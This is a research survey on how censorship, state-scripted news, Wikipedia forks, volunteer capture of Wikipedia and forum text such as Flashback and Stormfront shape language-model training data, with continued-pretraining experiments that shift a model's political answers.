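| Freedom | − | −0.62* | 0.06 | −0.29 | −0.51* |
| Democracy | − | −0.50* | −0.56* | −0.40 | −0.97* |
| Election | − | −0.27 | −0.33* | −0.43* | −0.91* |
| Collective action | − | −0.66* | −0.09 | −0.81* | −0.10 |
| Denounced figures | − | −0.91* | 0.50 | 0.44 | −0.06 |
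| Social control | + | 0.70* | 0.68* | 0.82* | 0.58* |
| Surveillance | + | 0.09 | 0.73* | 0.31 | 0.84* |
| Communist Party | + | 1.05* | 1.39* | 1.39* | 1.22* |
| Historical events | + | 0.14 | 0.27* | 0.29 | 0.22* |
| Praised figures | + | 0.59* | 1.17* | 1.51* | 1.29* |

Most of the differences have the predicted sign, and Baike usually differs from Wikipedia in the same direction as the *People's Daily* does. But some results depend on the word list. For example, Baike associates freedom more with chaos and less with stability than Wikipedia does, but there is no real difference on the general list.

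The prediction failed for people the Party denounces, whose associations on the general list are more favourable in Baike than in Wikipedia. Yang and Roberts suspect that Baike has too little text about them. Wikipedia is much smaller, but it had more linking pages than Baike for two thirds of the 18 people. Scarce text would make the score noisy, but chance would rarely produce a difference this large in the unexpected direction (one-sided p = 0.99). Another possible explanation is that uncensored articles on dissidents contain many negative words because they describe arrest and prison. Removing that material would make the associations more favourable without the censors intending it.

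The largest effects concern the Party and the people it praises, but they are weak evidence about missing text. Baike's source rules keep criticism out of articles on leaders and also bring official wording in. Its text may therefore differ from Wikipedia's because official wording was added, as in the state-scripted news that Waight and colleagues traced. The two encyclopedias also have different writers. Yang and Roberts acknowledge that they cannot isolate the effect of censorship, and call Chinese Wikipedia the closest approximation to an uncensored Baike.

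They then tested whether the choice of embeddings affects how programs label news headlines as positive or negative. They trained the programs on a random sample of 5,000 Chinese headlines with human labels and tested them on about 12,600 Google News headlines that contained the target words. The main analysis leaves out neutral headlines. The Baike and Wikipedia versions of each program differed only in their embeddings.

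The two versions were about equally accurate, at 82.8% for Baike and 81.6% for Wikipedia with the best of three methods, but they made different mistakes. With all three methods, the Baike version rated headlines about freedom and collective action more negatively than the Wikipedia version did, and headlines about praised figures more positively. Ratings of headlines about the Party did not differ consistently, although the Party had shown one of the largest effects in the embeddings. Differences between embeddings therefore do not always carry over to a program that uses them.

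One headline reported the Taiwanese president's hope that Hong Kong could enjoy democracy as Taiwan does. One of the Baike programs classified it as negative, while its Wikipedia counterpart and the human labeller classified it as positive. On another headline, which asked whether freedom was to blame for "cancel culture", the Baike program's label matched the human's and the Wikipedia program's did not. Associations in an uncensored corpus can also cause errors.

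### Tests on chatbots

These word embeddings give a word the same numbers wherever it occurs, while a language model takes the surrounding text into account and is usually trained on far more than one encyclopedia. The 2021 results therefore show that censored text can change what a program learns, but not how much it changes a chatbot's answers.

Ahmed and Knockel (2024), in *The Impact of Online Censorship on LLMs*, searched Common Crawl, a source of training text, for 326 websites known to follow Chinese censorship rules. They found pages from all but one, the Macao government's site. They also proposed a test that asks the same question in simplified characters, which mainland China uses, and in traditional characters, which Taiwan and Hong Kong mainly use. The question can have identical words and grammar in both scripts, so translation cannot explain a difference between the answers.

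Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt (2025), in *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs*, ran the test on seven American models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They asked each model about 582 censored keywords, 500 political prisoners and 65 other sensitive subjects, with 491 ordinary nouns as a control. In one example, they asked ChatGPT about the Uyghurs, a mainly Muslim people in northwest China. When the question was in simplified characters, the answer mentioned "some tense relations" with Han people. When it was in traditional characters, the answer described surveillance, camps and genocide.

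To compare thousands of answers, the team trained a classifier to distinguish Baike articles from Chinese Wikipedia articles. It also correctly sorted 91% of a separate set of news articles from Chinese state media and the Chinese edition of *The New York Times*. GPT-4o, both Gemini models and Llama 3.2 gave significantly more answers resembling censored text when answering in simplified characters than in traditional ones. Llama 3.2 showed a difference for the ordinary nouns too, so its result may have little to do with censorship. For the two Claude models, the classifier instead marked almost none of the simplified answers as censored, but a substantial share of the traditional ones.

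The team also counted any significant difference in refusals between scripts as possible evidence of censorship bias, regardless of which script had more. Six of the seven models showed such a difference when questioned in Chinese, but four of those six refused more often in traditional characters. Refusals are in any case a poor sign that text is missing from the training data. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) separates "hard" censorship, an explicit refusal, from "soft" censorship, the silent omission of a viewpoint. Gaps in the training data should mostly cause omissions, whereas refusals more often come from post-training or a filter.

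Of the 56 tests, eight per model, 32 gave significant results, and Ahmed and colleagues conclude that every model shows some censorship bias. Chance alone would produce about three significant results, but the ordinary nouns produced 18, with fewer than half as many subjects. Much of the difference between the scripts therefore seems to come from causes other than censorship, such as regional culture or the amount of text in each script. The remaining difference is consistent with the missing-text explanation, but the training data are secret, and the team acknowledges that it can make only limited causal claims.

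Large multilingual models may also learn from other text what is missing from the mainland Chinese web. Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, many of them about people and events that China censors. When questioned in Chinese, OpenAI's GPT models rarely or never refused, and between 6% and 10% of their answers were completely inaccurate. They had evidently learned something about most of these subjects, perhaps from English text or from Chinese text published abroad. A model developed in China described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist. Such an answer could result from missing text or from a developer's content restrictions, and the answer alone is not enough to tell which.

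### A Russian copy of Wikipedia

China's rival encyclopedias have different texts throughout. Russia's can be compared more closely because Ruwiki, launched in June 2023, began as a copy of Russian Wikipedia. Ruwiki's editors then changed the copy to comply with Russian law. Its founder, Vladimir Medeyko, had been director of Wikimedia Russia, a local organisation supporting Wikipedia. Trokhymovych, Kosovan and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Knowledge Manipulation in a Russian Wikipedia Fork*, compared 1.9 million articles in the two versions as they stood between May and September 2023.

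More than 97% of the Russian Wikipedia articles compared were identical on Ruwiki. Ruwiki's editors had changed 1.75%, and another 0.92% were unavailable. But the changed articles drew 14.2% of Russian Wikipedia's page views, about eight times their share of the articles. The editors had changed 77.5% of the articles linked to both Ukraine and Russia.

About 44% of the classified changes concerned the war. Some 24% of all changes described occupied places as part of Russia instead of Ukraine, for example by replacing "Donetsk Oblast" with "Donetsk People's Republic". Another 11% altered the terms for the war, often by removing words such as "invasion", and 8% removed or softened the reasons for sanctions. Only 0.5% concerned LGBT subjects. These shares are approximate because a language model classified the edits, and its labels fitted 92% of them after a correction step. The editors also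 removed many references to Ukrainian government websites and added references to official Russian ones, so Ruwiki, like Baike, combines removal with replacement.

Cleaning a training corpus could magnify these small edits. If an article differs from the original by only a few sentences, deduplication will probably treat the two as copies and keep one. If it kept Ruwiki's version, the corpus would lose Wikipedia's wording. Trokhymovych and colleagues report that Medeyko has announced plans to train language models on Ruwiki, but they did not test how Ruwiki affects a model.

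Russia has not yet replaced Wikipedia. In 2023, the Kremlin said that a full Russian equivalent had to come before any closure, according to the Vesti.az news report *В России перестала открываться «Википедия»* ("Wikipedia has stopped opening in Russia"). Users across the country lost access on 28 August 2026 and regained it later that day, according to The Moscow Times' *Access Restored to Wikipedia in Russia After Overnight Outage* (2026). Kolomychenko (2026) writes in *What Will Happen if Russia Designates Wikipedia as “Undesirable?”* that Russia still has no viable domestic alternative. Taking part in the work of an "undesirable" organisation is an offence under Russian law, so the label could frighten off editors in Russia, whereas a block mainly cuts off readers.

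### When volunteers do the removing

Viewpoints can disappear from an encyclopedia without any state censor. *Governance Capture in a Self-Governing Community* (Kharazian, Starbird and Hill, 2023) describes how a small group of administrators, who are volunteers with special powers, controlled Croatian Wikipedia from about 2011 to 2020 and introduced far-right bias and disinformation. The administrators reversed the edits of people who disagreed with them and banned some of those people from the site.

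The article on Jasenovac, a concentration camp that Croatia's fascist regime ran during the Second World War, shows the result. From 2017 to 2020, Croatian Wikipedia called the camp a "collection and labor camp", while the English, German, French and Spanish editions called it a concentration and extermination camp. The Croatian article also gave deniers' low estimates of the number of victims the same weight as historians' figures.

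Serbian Wikipedia faced similar threats but largely escaped capture. Kharazian and colleagues conclude from interviews with editors that Croatian Wikipedia was a more valuable target, was less open to new administrators early on, and relied more on personal ties than on formal procedures. The study has only two main cases, so it can suggest these causes but not establish how much each mattered.

Other volunteers had removed many of the administrators by 2020, and the Wikimedia Foundation, which hosts Wikipedia, published a critical report in 2021. Smallbones (2021) wrote in *Croatian Wikipedia* that the report might help resolve the case. Training corpora may still contain older versions of the articles, since FineWeb-2 draws on crawls going back to 2013. A model could also learn about Jasenovac from Serbian and Bosnian pages, which share much of their vocabulary with Croatian ones. No one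 seems to have measured whether the capture changed any model's answers in Croatian.

### Ordinary moderation

Laws and platform rules also remove viewpoints unevenly in countries with a free press. Holocaust denial is a crime in Germany but legal in the United States, so a German forum has to delete posts that an American one may keep. Many people would defend some of this removal, but it still makes some statements rarer in one language's corpus than in another's.

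The method of removal also affects what is lost. If a platform hides a post only in the country where it is illegal, a crawler in another country can still collect it, as it can a blocked website, but later crawls will miss a post that the platform deletes worldwide. Automated moderation mostly relies on keywords and often misses context, according to *Revealing Hidden Mechanisms of Cross-Country Content Moderation with Natural Language Processing* (2025). A keyword filter may therefore delete posts that condemn a slur along with posts that use it as an insult. If a platform has a good word list for one language and a crude one for another, the same policy will remove different things in each.

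Rules enforced by volunteers also introduce bias. Wikipedia asks editors to support claims with published sources, which keeps out many falsehoods but also limits coverage of groups that newspapers and scholars rarely write about. Editors in each language edition interpret and enforce their own policies.

The study of moderation decisions does not measure effects on models, and nobody seems to have tested how hate-speech laws or platform rules change a model's political answers. A direct test would train one model on a moderated corpus and another on the same corpus with the deleted posts restored, but platforms seldom release those posts. Counting a platform's deletions would not be enough to measure the effect, because some of its users may post the same views on a lightly moderated forum that crawlers can read.

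## What do forums and fringe sites add in smaller languages?

In a language with few large sites, a single discussion forum can supply a tenth of a model's training text. This happened in Swedish with Flashback, which covers almost any subject. AI Sweden, the country's national AI centre, included Flashback in the corpus for its GPT-SW3 models and published the size of each source. There is much less evidence on how forum text changes a model's answers.

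A forum's share of a corpus depends on how much other text the builders can get. In *The Nordic Pile*, a blog post about the corpus of the same name, Sahlgren (2022) explains that the National Library of Sweden stores all text published in the country but declined to share it with the project. The finished corpus had about 94 GB of English books and 1.15 GB of Swedish ones. It had almost 34 GB from the forum Flashback, which anyone can read online.

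Forum posts contain slang, spelling mistakes and swearing, and their writers reply to one another, so a model can learn from them how people chat and argue. But the most active users write most of the text. Suppose a forum has 1,000 members, of whom 990 write one post each and ten write 500 each. Those ten write 5,000 of the 5,990 posts, or 83%, so a model trained on the forum would learn mainly from them. It is unclear how unevenly posts are spread among users of the Swedish forum Flashback, because the published counts are by subject, not by user.

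### A model trained only on Flashback

Norlund and Stenbom (2021), in *Building a Swedish Open-Domain Conversational Language Model*, trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters entirely on text from the forum Flashback. Flashback opened in 1996 and became one of Sweden's most popular social media sites. It is also notorious for anonymous talk about drugs, prostitution and conspiracy theories.

The researchers used a complete, unfiltered copy from September 2020, with 55 million posts in nearly two million threads (23.5 GB). The sections on society and politics held 30% of the posts, and the drugs section held another 6%. Politics threads were unusually long, averaging 62 posts, compared with 14 in the computing section.

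Each training example began with the forum section and thread title, then gave the posts in order. Flashback users often quote the post they are answering, and the researchers kept these quotations. If 20 people quote a post in full, its text appears 21 times in the thread. Posts that provoke many replies can therefore gain extra weight in training, even if the replies disagree with them.

To test the model, Norlund and Stenbom took 120 threads that were not in its training data and cut each to its first two or three posts. They then made a second version of each thread by replacing the last post with the model's reply. Six raters, in two groups of three, judged whether anything suggested that a machine had written the last post and whether the post added information. No rater saw both versions of a thread.

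By majority vote, the raters found 68% of the model's replies humanlike and 48% informative, compared with 95% and 83% of the real replies. Raters were instructed not to look up factual claims they were unsure about, so a fluent but false reply could be rated both humanlike and informative.

The study did not measure harmful or political output. Its sample left out the sections on drugs and sex, and the raters did not judge whether a reply was offensive or which side it took. The raters did remark that the model's replies were short and straightforward, and contained less venting of opinions than the human ones. The way the researchers generated the replies may partly explain this, because such methods tend to favour short text. The model did pick up some of the forum's habits, and often produced a moderator's notice about locking a duplicate thread until the researchers banned words such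 as "mod".

Norlund and Stenbom warn that biased conversational models could spread discrimination, and that people could use such models to mass-produce false news and comments. They also mention a bot based on OpenAI's GPT-3 that discussed suicide and conspiracy theories on Reddit in 2020. They say researchers should examine their model's biases, find out how these affect applications, and look for ways to reduce them, and they planned to make the model available for that work. They did not test a filter or any other specific remedy.

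### The forum share of GPT-SW3's training text

GPT-SW3 was trained on a much broader corpus, the Nordic Pile, which contains Swedish, Danish, Norwegian, Icelandic and English text as well as computer code. *The Nordic Pile* (Öhman, Verlinden and colleagues, 2023) reports 33.75 GB of text from Flashback after cleaning and 29.48 GB from Familjeliv, a forum mainly about parenthood and family life. The corpus has 314.48 GB of Swedish text, so Flashback makes up about 10.7% of the Swedish text and Familjeliv about 9.4%. The true shares may be slightly higher, because the pages from Common Crawl could include other copies of forum posts.

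The builders then changed the proportions for training by repeating some text and dropping some. The table shows selected categories of the resulting mixture as shares of the Swedish text (Ekgren, Cuba Gyllensten and colleagues, 2024, *GPT-SW3*). The conversational category consists almost entirely of the two forums.

| Swedish text | Size | Share before weighting | Times used in training | Share after weighting |
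|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pages from Common Crawl | 188.94 GB | 60.1% | 1.05 | 43.9% |
| Conversational text | 65.61 GB | 20.9% | 2.11 | 29.3% |
| Academic articles | 16.49 GB | 5.2% | 1.90 | 6.4% |
| Books | 1.15 GB | 0.4% | 2.11 | 0.3% |
| Wikipedia | 1.03 GB | 0.3% | 3.16 | 0.8% |

The shares before weighting are by file size, while those after weighting appear to be by tokens, so small differences between the two columns may only reflect the different units. The increase for conversational text is too large for that. If the builders repeated all conversational text equally, Flashback made up about 15% of the Swedish training text, roughly 18 times as much as Wikipedia.

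In explaining the weighting, Sahlgren mentions reducing noisy web pages and increasing edited sources such as Wikipedia. The final mixture does both, but it also uses each forum post about twice. This fits the project's stated aim of reflecting the dialects, social groups and interests of Swedish citizens. Öhman and colleagues likewise say that mixing edited text with blogs and forums is a way to cover many styles and topics.

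The team knew that the forums contained hate speech and decided not to filter it out. Sahlgren writes that a model that has seen such language may be more versatile and could, for example, help researchers or moderators detect it, but that it can also reproduce the language and so reinforce discrimination. The team left out some subforums for privacy reasons and replaced usernames on Flashback and Reddit with random names from official lists. It also planned a panel of experts from the humanities and social sciences to review the model's outputs and reconsider the filtering.

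The cleaning rules were less strict for forums than for the rest of the web. In Öhman and colleagues' settings, a filter for flagged words applied to pages from Common Crawl but not to conversational text. The filter could therefore remove an abusive thread that came from Common Crawl, but not the same thread from the team's own copy of the forum.

Sahlgren concedes that the data probably represent Swedish internet discourse and the public sector quite well, but not necessarily the whole population. I find the first claim easier to accept for the choice of sites than for the people writing on them, since neither forum's users are a representative sample of Swedish internet users.

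The corpus has far less conversational text in the other Nordic languages, at 2.2% of the Danish text and 0.4% of both the Norwegian and the Icelandic. The team downloaded two big Swedish forums, but its list of sources has no Danish or Norwegian equivalent, so the lower shares aren't evidence that Danes and Norwegians argue less online. A forum's share of a corpus can depend as much on which sources the builders choose as on the language.

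Reddit has 59.17 GB in the Nordic Pile across all languages, so it could make up as much as 12% of the English text, about the same as Flashback's share of the Swedish text. But the Nordic Pile contains only a small sample of the English text available, and builders who want less Reddit can easily add other sources, while Swedish builders had fewer alternatives.

More text is now available. *SWEb* (2024), also from AI Sweden, presents a web corpus with 1.01 trillion tokens in the Scandinavian languages. At GPT-SW3's average of about 3.8 bytes per token, the Flashback text comes to about nine billion tokens, which would be less than 1% of a corpus the size of SWEb, compared with 5.6% of the Nordic-language text in the Nordic Pile. In *Reading the News* (2026), a study of Swedish journalism, newer models of similar size beat the 6.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-SW3 on most tests. The 11%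 figure describes one well-documented corpus, and current models may have been trained on a very different mixture.

### Dutch sites in mC4

In June 2023, Joris Veerbeek of Utrecht Data School and Eva Hofman of the weekly magazine *De Groene Amsterdammer* published an investigation of the Dutch sources behind chatbots. They ranked the Dutch sites in mC4, Google's multilingual corpus. Utrecht University's *Article by Data School and De Groene on the sources of ChatGPT* summarises their findings as copyright violations, private data and fake news.

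According to a Techzine news report, *ChatGPT based on illegal sites, private data and piracy*, the largest source in the corpus was Docplayer, with 3.6%. Docplayer collects documents from around the internet, including CVs and tax returns, so its presence is mainly a privacy and copyright problem. Tripadvisor's Dutch site made up 1.9% and a database of court rulings 1.2%. The report also names several fringe sites, including the anti-Islamic blog E.J. Bron, but does not give their shares.

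The best-known finding concerns Stormfront, a neo-Nazi forum. Van Raan and Weerwind (2023) quote the original passage in *Aanhangsel van de Handelingen*, an exchange of written questions and answers in the Dutch parliament. According to that passage, Stormfront is among the 200 most used sites, one place below RTL Nieuws, a commercial broadcaster's news service, so AI learns about as much from one as from the other.

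Despite its rank, Stormfront probably supplied only a small share of the text. The site in eleventh place had only 0.3%, so any site below it had at most that much. Stormfront was probably well below eleventh place, since the article describes it as being in the top 200. The same list included Wikipedia and nearly every large Dutch newspaper, and Van Raan's questions cite 594,000 articles from the newspaper *NRC* alone. Mainstream news as a whole therefore supplied far more of the text than Stormfront did.

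Even a small share of the text could matter on subjects that few other sites discuss in the same terms. Stormfront, for example, might supply much of the Dutch text that uses a particular conspiracy theory's vocabulary, though it would add little about football to a model trained on thousands of Dutch pages about the sport. Testing this would require counts by subject, like those Waight and colleagues made for Chinese politics, rather than a ranking of whole sites.

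The ranking also doesn't show what ChatGPT learned from. Google built mC4 for its own model, mT5, and OpenAI has not published a list of the sites in its training data. Techzine reports that the investigation considered it very likely that OpenAI's model used mC4, partly because multilingual corpora are hard to compile and therefore rare. But a large company can process Common Crawl itself, and Öhman and colleagues note that OpenAI used a filtered and deduplicated version of that archive for GPT-3, along with selected other sources. A Stormfront page could have passed Google's filters and failed OpenAI's, or the reverse, and OpenAI could have given Dutch text a different weight.

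For the same reason, the ranking cannot show how well OpenAI's quality filter works on Dutch, because mC4 was made without that filter. Weerwind, the minister who answered Van Raan's questions, said he could not verify the findings. De Groene Amsterdammer's *Heeaal leuk mensen Haha* (2025) later presented the findings as a discovery about the Dutch sources used to train chatbots, which is a broader claim than an analysis of mC4 can support.

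The findings apply to mT5 and are relevant to open models trained on CulturaX, which includes mC4 text after further cleaning. For a closed model, it would be more direct to test whether the model has memorised distinctive Stormfront posts, provided no other site had copied them. Dutch developers can avoid some of the uncertainty by using documented sources, such as the 36 billion Dutch tokens that van Oort, Brinkkemper and colleagues (2026) collected for the GPT-NL project.

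### Does a forum change a model's politics?

Neither the Swedish projects nor the Dutch investigation isolated a forum's effect on a model's political stance. Norlund and Stenbom had no comparison model trained on other Swedish text. Ekgren and colleagues measured how well GPT-SW3 predicts text and how it performs on standard English-language tests. They report that about six months of restricted release revealed no significant flaws or adversarial effects, but they describe no test of political opinions.

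Researchers could test Flashback's effect directly by training two models on the same Swedish corpus, except that one would include Flashback and the other an equal amount of different text. Replacing Flashback with newspaper articles would change the style as well as the opinions, whereas replacing it with Familjeliv would keep the informal style and change mainly the users and subjects. Researchers would also have to score tone and stance separately, because a model can learn to swear like a forum user without adopting that user's views on immigration.

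Outsiders cannot easily run this test on GPT-SW3. The models are open, but Öhman and colleagues write that European law does not allow them to share the processed corpus.

The effect of forum text on a model's political answers is hard to predict, because a thread often contains both sides of an argument. A model trained on it learns to continue posts from either side, and the wording of a question may determine which side it imitates. Forum text could therefore make the model's political answers more variable without changing their average.

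## Does training on this text change a model's political answers?

To find out whether a kind of text changes a model's answers, researchers need to compare two copies of the same model, one trained with the text and one without. Comparing two commercial models can't isolate the text's effect, because the models also differ in size, post-training and much else. The best experiment of this kind on state media is Chinese and used fairly small open models.

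The method predates the work on state media. Feng, Park and colleagues (2023), in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, further pretrained English models on left-leaning or right-leaning news and social media posts. The models' responses to political statements moved towards the side they had trained on. In an account published by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, the team explains that earlier studies of bias often used openly toxic comments, which are less common on the web than ordinary political argument and fairly easy to filter out. Ordinary political argument is much harder to filter, so it is a more realistic test. However, the study used partisan text rather than government text, and its models were far smaller than today's.

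### The Chinese experiment

Waight and colleagues could not change the training data of a commercial model, so they continued the pretraining of the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, an open model from Meta. Its original training data contained very little Chinese, and therefore almost no Chinese state-coordinated media. This made the original model a good stand-in for one trained without such text.

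The team gave three copies of the model different Chinese text:

- news articles that earlier research had traced to central government scripts
- unscripted articles from the same group of 46 Party and commercial newspapers, which the state also controls
- random web pages from CulturaX, excluding any with a similarity above 0.1 to state-coordinated articles

Training on the random pages shows the general effect of extra Chinese text. Training on the unscripted articles shows the effect of text that controlled newspapers write themselves, so any further shift from training on the scripted articles should come from the scripts.

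That last comparison would be misleading if the scripted articles covered party congresses and the unscripted ones covered football. The team therefore used a topic model, software that groups documents by the words they tend to share, to pair each scripted article with an unscripted one on a similar topic, from the same year and of similar length. This produced 41,517 pairs and left 12.7% of the scripted articles unpaired. The topics were broad, such as "local politics", and the team acknowledges that some differences in subject remain. The team matched the random web pages by length only.

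Each copy then trained on 64,000 examples of up to 512 tokens. That is at most 33 million tokens, a tiny fraction of CulturaX. There were more examples than articles, so some articles must have been split into several examples or repeated. The team saved each copy after every 6,400 examples to see how the effect grew.

To save computing power, the team used a method called LoRA, which leaves the model's original parameters alone and trains a small correction to them. If *W* is one of the model's large tables of numbers, the new table is

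*W*′ = *W* + *BA*

where *B* is tall and narrow and *A* is short and wide. For a table of 5,000 by 5,000, *W* has 25 million numbers. With a width of 32, the main setting in the experiment, *B* and *A* have only 320,000 between them. A width of 8 gave much the same results.

Finally, every saved version and the untreated model went through the same short post-training on 6,706 instructions with answers, mostly in English, so that they could answer questions. Waight and colleagues call the untreated model the "base model", although it also had this post-training.

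### What "almost 80%" means

The team asked each version in Chinese 144 questions about China. Some were about leaders, such as whether Xi Jinping is a good leader, and many were about institutions, such as whether the courts are corrupt or elections are fair. GPT-4o compared each answer with the untreated model's answer to the same question and chose the one that reflected more positively on China.

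The win rate is the share of questions on which the judge chose the newly trained copy. A win rate of 50% means no difference from the untreated model, according to the project's web page, *How state coordinated media exposure during pretraining shapes model responses*. After training on only 6,400 examples of scripted news, the copy's win rate was almost 80%, or about 115 of the 144 questions.

The win rate measures how consistently the answers moved in one direction. It gives little information about how far they moved or where they ended up, so an 80% win rate does not mean that 80% of the answers praised the government. If the untreated model calls an election "rigged" and the trained copy calls it "flawed", the trained copy wins, although neither answer is praise. If both answers praise the government, one of them still wins.

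The team therefore also had GPT-4o judge whether each answer, taken on its own, reflected positively on China. Scripted news again raised the share of positive answers more than the other two corpora did.

With 144 questions, a win rate of 80% has a margin of error of about 6.5 percentage points, which accounts only for the choice of questions. In the main experiment, the team trained one copy of the model per corpus, so the experiment does not show how much the result would vary if they repeated the training with the same text in a different order.

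### Three corpora, one direction

Training on any of the three corpora made answers to Chinese questions about China more favourable than the untreated model's, and scripted news had the strongest effect. Some of the almost 80% figure therefore comes from training on Chinese text of any kind. The gap between the copy trained on scripted news and the other two better measures what the scripts contributed.

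Random web pages may have had an effect for several reasons. People may write more favorably about China's institutions in Chinese than in English, the language of most of Llama 2's original training text. The team removed pages that resembled its two collections of state-coordinated articles, but this would not catch everything the state publishes or influences. Training on Chinese text may also have made the model's answers more fluent, which could sway the judge.

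The team also asked about Russia, North Korea, Germany, Britain and the United States, and those answers changed much less, which makes a general drift towards cheerful answers a less likely explanation. Answers about China shifted in the same direction whether the questions were in English or Chinese, but the shift was smaller in English.

The project publishes sample answers from the untreated model and from each copy after all 64,000 examples. The table paraphrases the English translations.

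| Training text | Is China an autocracy? | Are Chinese local elections fair and just? |
|---|---|---|
| None (untreated) | Yes, power is concentrated in the central government. | To a certain extent. They follow the law, and there is monitoring of the results. |
| Scripted news | No, China is a democratic country, and its socialist system reflects "people's democracy". | Yes. The government is committed to openness and severely punishes misconduct. |
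| Unscripted news | No, it is a unitary socialist state with a hybrid political system. | Yes, but there are problems, such as candidates needing government approval. |
| Random web pages | Yes, it is an autocratic state led by the Communist Party. | Yes. China has a multi-party system, and voting is free. |

The answers about autocracy fit the team's explanation, because the copy trained on scripts repeats the official position and the copy trained on random pages does not. The answers about elections fit less well. The copy trained on random pages gives an answer about as favourable as the one trained on scripts, but it is wrong about how China is governed. It may have reproduced a stock description of elections in some other country. An answer can therefore win in this experiment by being mistaken as well as by repeating an official line.

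It is also unclear why the scripts have an extra effect. They may carry a more favourable message, or the model may learn them more easily because their wording repeats. The team removed duplicates before training, but many near-copies probably remained. The 6,499 most widely reprinted scripted articles fell into only 1,788 groups of similar texts, so the training data could contain the same statement several times in slightly different versions. Training another copy of the model on one version of each script would help separate the effect of repetition from that of the message. If the effect depends on repetition, deduplicating real corpora would weaken it.

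### Other languages and a newer model

The team put the same questions to the scripted copy in seven languages besides simplified Chinese. The effect spilled over to traditional Chinese, Japanese and Korean in line with the number of shared tokens. Vietnamese, Russian and Spanish were less affected than traditional Chinese and Japanese. Vietnamese has many words of Chinese origin but uses the Latin alphabet, so the weaker effect there suggests that shared characters matter more than shared word origins, though Llama 2 may also handle some of these languages better than others.

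A full repeat of the experiment with Llama 3.1 8B, a newer model of eight billion parameters, led to the same conclusions. Training on scripted news made its answers about China more favourable, and the effect again spread to other languages. The result is therefore not specific to Llama 2, although both models come from Meta.

Changing the post-training made more difference. When the team translated the 6,706 instructions and answers into Chinese, the gap between the untreated model and all three copies shrank. The Chinese instructions may have overwritten part of what the copies had just learned, or they may have moved the untreated model's Chinese answers closer to those of the copies. Commercial developers post-train their models in many languages and on far more examples, so the version with English instructions probably overstates how much of the effect would remain in a commercial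 chatbot.

### Would the effect be as large in a model trained from scratch?

Most of the differences between this experiment and ordinary pretraining would exaggerate the effect, but a few would reduce it.

The timing of the training probably exaggerates the effect. The copies were trained on the state news last, in one unbroken block, which left little later training to overwrite what they had learned from it. Such overwriting is known as catastrophic forgetting. In ordinary pretraining, an article about a party congress might come near the beginning, followed by trillions of tokens on other subjects. Waight and colleagues acknowledge this and present the experiment as evidence of a plausible mechanism.

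The only evidence on whether the shift lasts is that it survived post-training on 6,706 instructions in English and, in weaker form, on the same number in Chinese. This was a short test, and the team did not train the copies on a long stretch of ordinary text afterwards or compare early with late exposure to the same articles. The experiment therefore cannot show how much of the shift would last.

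The lack of competing text also exaggerates the effect. The scripted copy's extra training used only scripted news, and it had few other Chinese answers to draw on. In CulturaX, only a minority of the Chinese pages match state-coordinated text, even on political subjects. The full mixture also includes Taiwanese newspapers and Chinese Wikipedia, so a model trained on it can learn that official phrases usually appear in official documents and that other writers answer the same questions differently.

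Adding other Chinese text might not cancel the effect of state news. In the experiment, random Chinese web pages also made the model's answers more favourable to the government, so mixing them with state news would more likely give a result between the two curves.

Llama 2 was trained on far less Chinese than a commercial model would be, which makes it an unusual stand-in for one. Its amount of Chinese training text is closer to what a commercial model would have for a low-resource language. Waight and colleagues expect institutions to have the most influence in languages that are poorly represented in training and spoken mainly in one country. The experiment may therefore be a better guide to how state media could influence a commercial model's answers in Tajik than to how they influence its answers in Chinese.

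However, the scripted copy trained on only 41,517 articles, while about 3.1 million pages in CulturaX match state-coordinated media, roughly 75 times as many. LoRA also restricted how much the model could change. A developer who trains on all those pages and adjusts every parameter might see effects that this experiment was too small to produce.

But more text does not necessarily bring a proportionate change. The first tenth of the scripted examples raised the win rate from 50% to almost 80%, so the other nine tenths could add little more than 20 points. Answers could still have grown more flattering without raising the win rate, because a win counts the same whether the difference is slight or large. Comparing the saved versions also can't separate the effect of more text from that of longer training, because every version trained on more state news had also trained for longer.

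The effect of model size is harder to predict, because larger models memorise more official phrases but also retain more of the text that contradicts them.

The experiment is strong evidence that scripted news can make a model's answers more favourable to the Chinese government, but it provides little evidence of how much this has happened in any commercial model. A better estimate would require training several models from scratch on the same multilingual corpus, with the state-coordinated pages spread throughout, placed only at the end, or replaced with other Chinese pages. The models could be small, but training them would still cost much more than continued pretraining.

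### The political slant of English training text

Another approach is to measure the political content of a finished model's training text and see whether the model's answers resemble it. This is possible only where developers have published the text. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) studied three such open models, OLMo 3, Falcon2 and Pythia. Their training corpora are mainly in English and do not overlap.

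The team drew random samples of about 145,000 to 474,000 English documents from each corpus, leaving out sections of code and mathematics. Two language models classified each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral, and one of them broke ties. "Neutral" included everything without a clear political slant, such as recipes. The table shows the results for six sets of training text. Its last column shows how closely the pattern of political stances in the text matches that of the model trained on it, with 1 being a perfect match.

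| Training text | Stage and model | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Ratio | Correlation with the model's stances |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | Pretraining, OLMo 3 | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 | 0.92 |
| Dolmino 3 | Late pretraining, OLMo 3 | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 | 0.91 |
| RefinedWeb | Pretraining, Falcon2 | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 | 0.88 |
| The Pile | Pretraining, Pythia | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 | 0.66 (not significant) |
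| Example conversations | Post-training, OLMo 3 | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 | 0.96 |
| Preferred and rejected answers | Post-training, OLMo 3 | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 | 0.93 |

Left-leaning documents outnumber right-leaning ones in all six. The post-training text contains less political content, but that content is more one-sided. The true imbalance may be larger, because the classifier found 75% of the right-leaning articles and only 59% of the left-leaning ones in a test on American news articles.

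"Left" and "right" are largely American terms here, since the classifier's instructions were about bias towards Democratic or Republican views. The team also checked the skew by counting documents from news outlets on each side. Left-leaning outlets supplied 1.34% of RefinedWeb and right-leaning ones 0.22%. This check is weaker than it looks, because 74 of the 94 outlets on the list were left-leaning and the count included only documents that the classifier had already marked as left or right.

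### From skewed text to skewed answers

For the correlations, Ceron and colleagues used eight policy issues, including migration, welfare and environmental protection. If *S* documents support a policy and *O* oppose it, the stance of the corpus is

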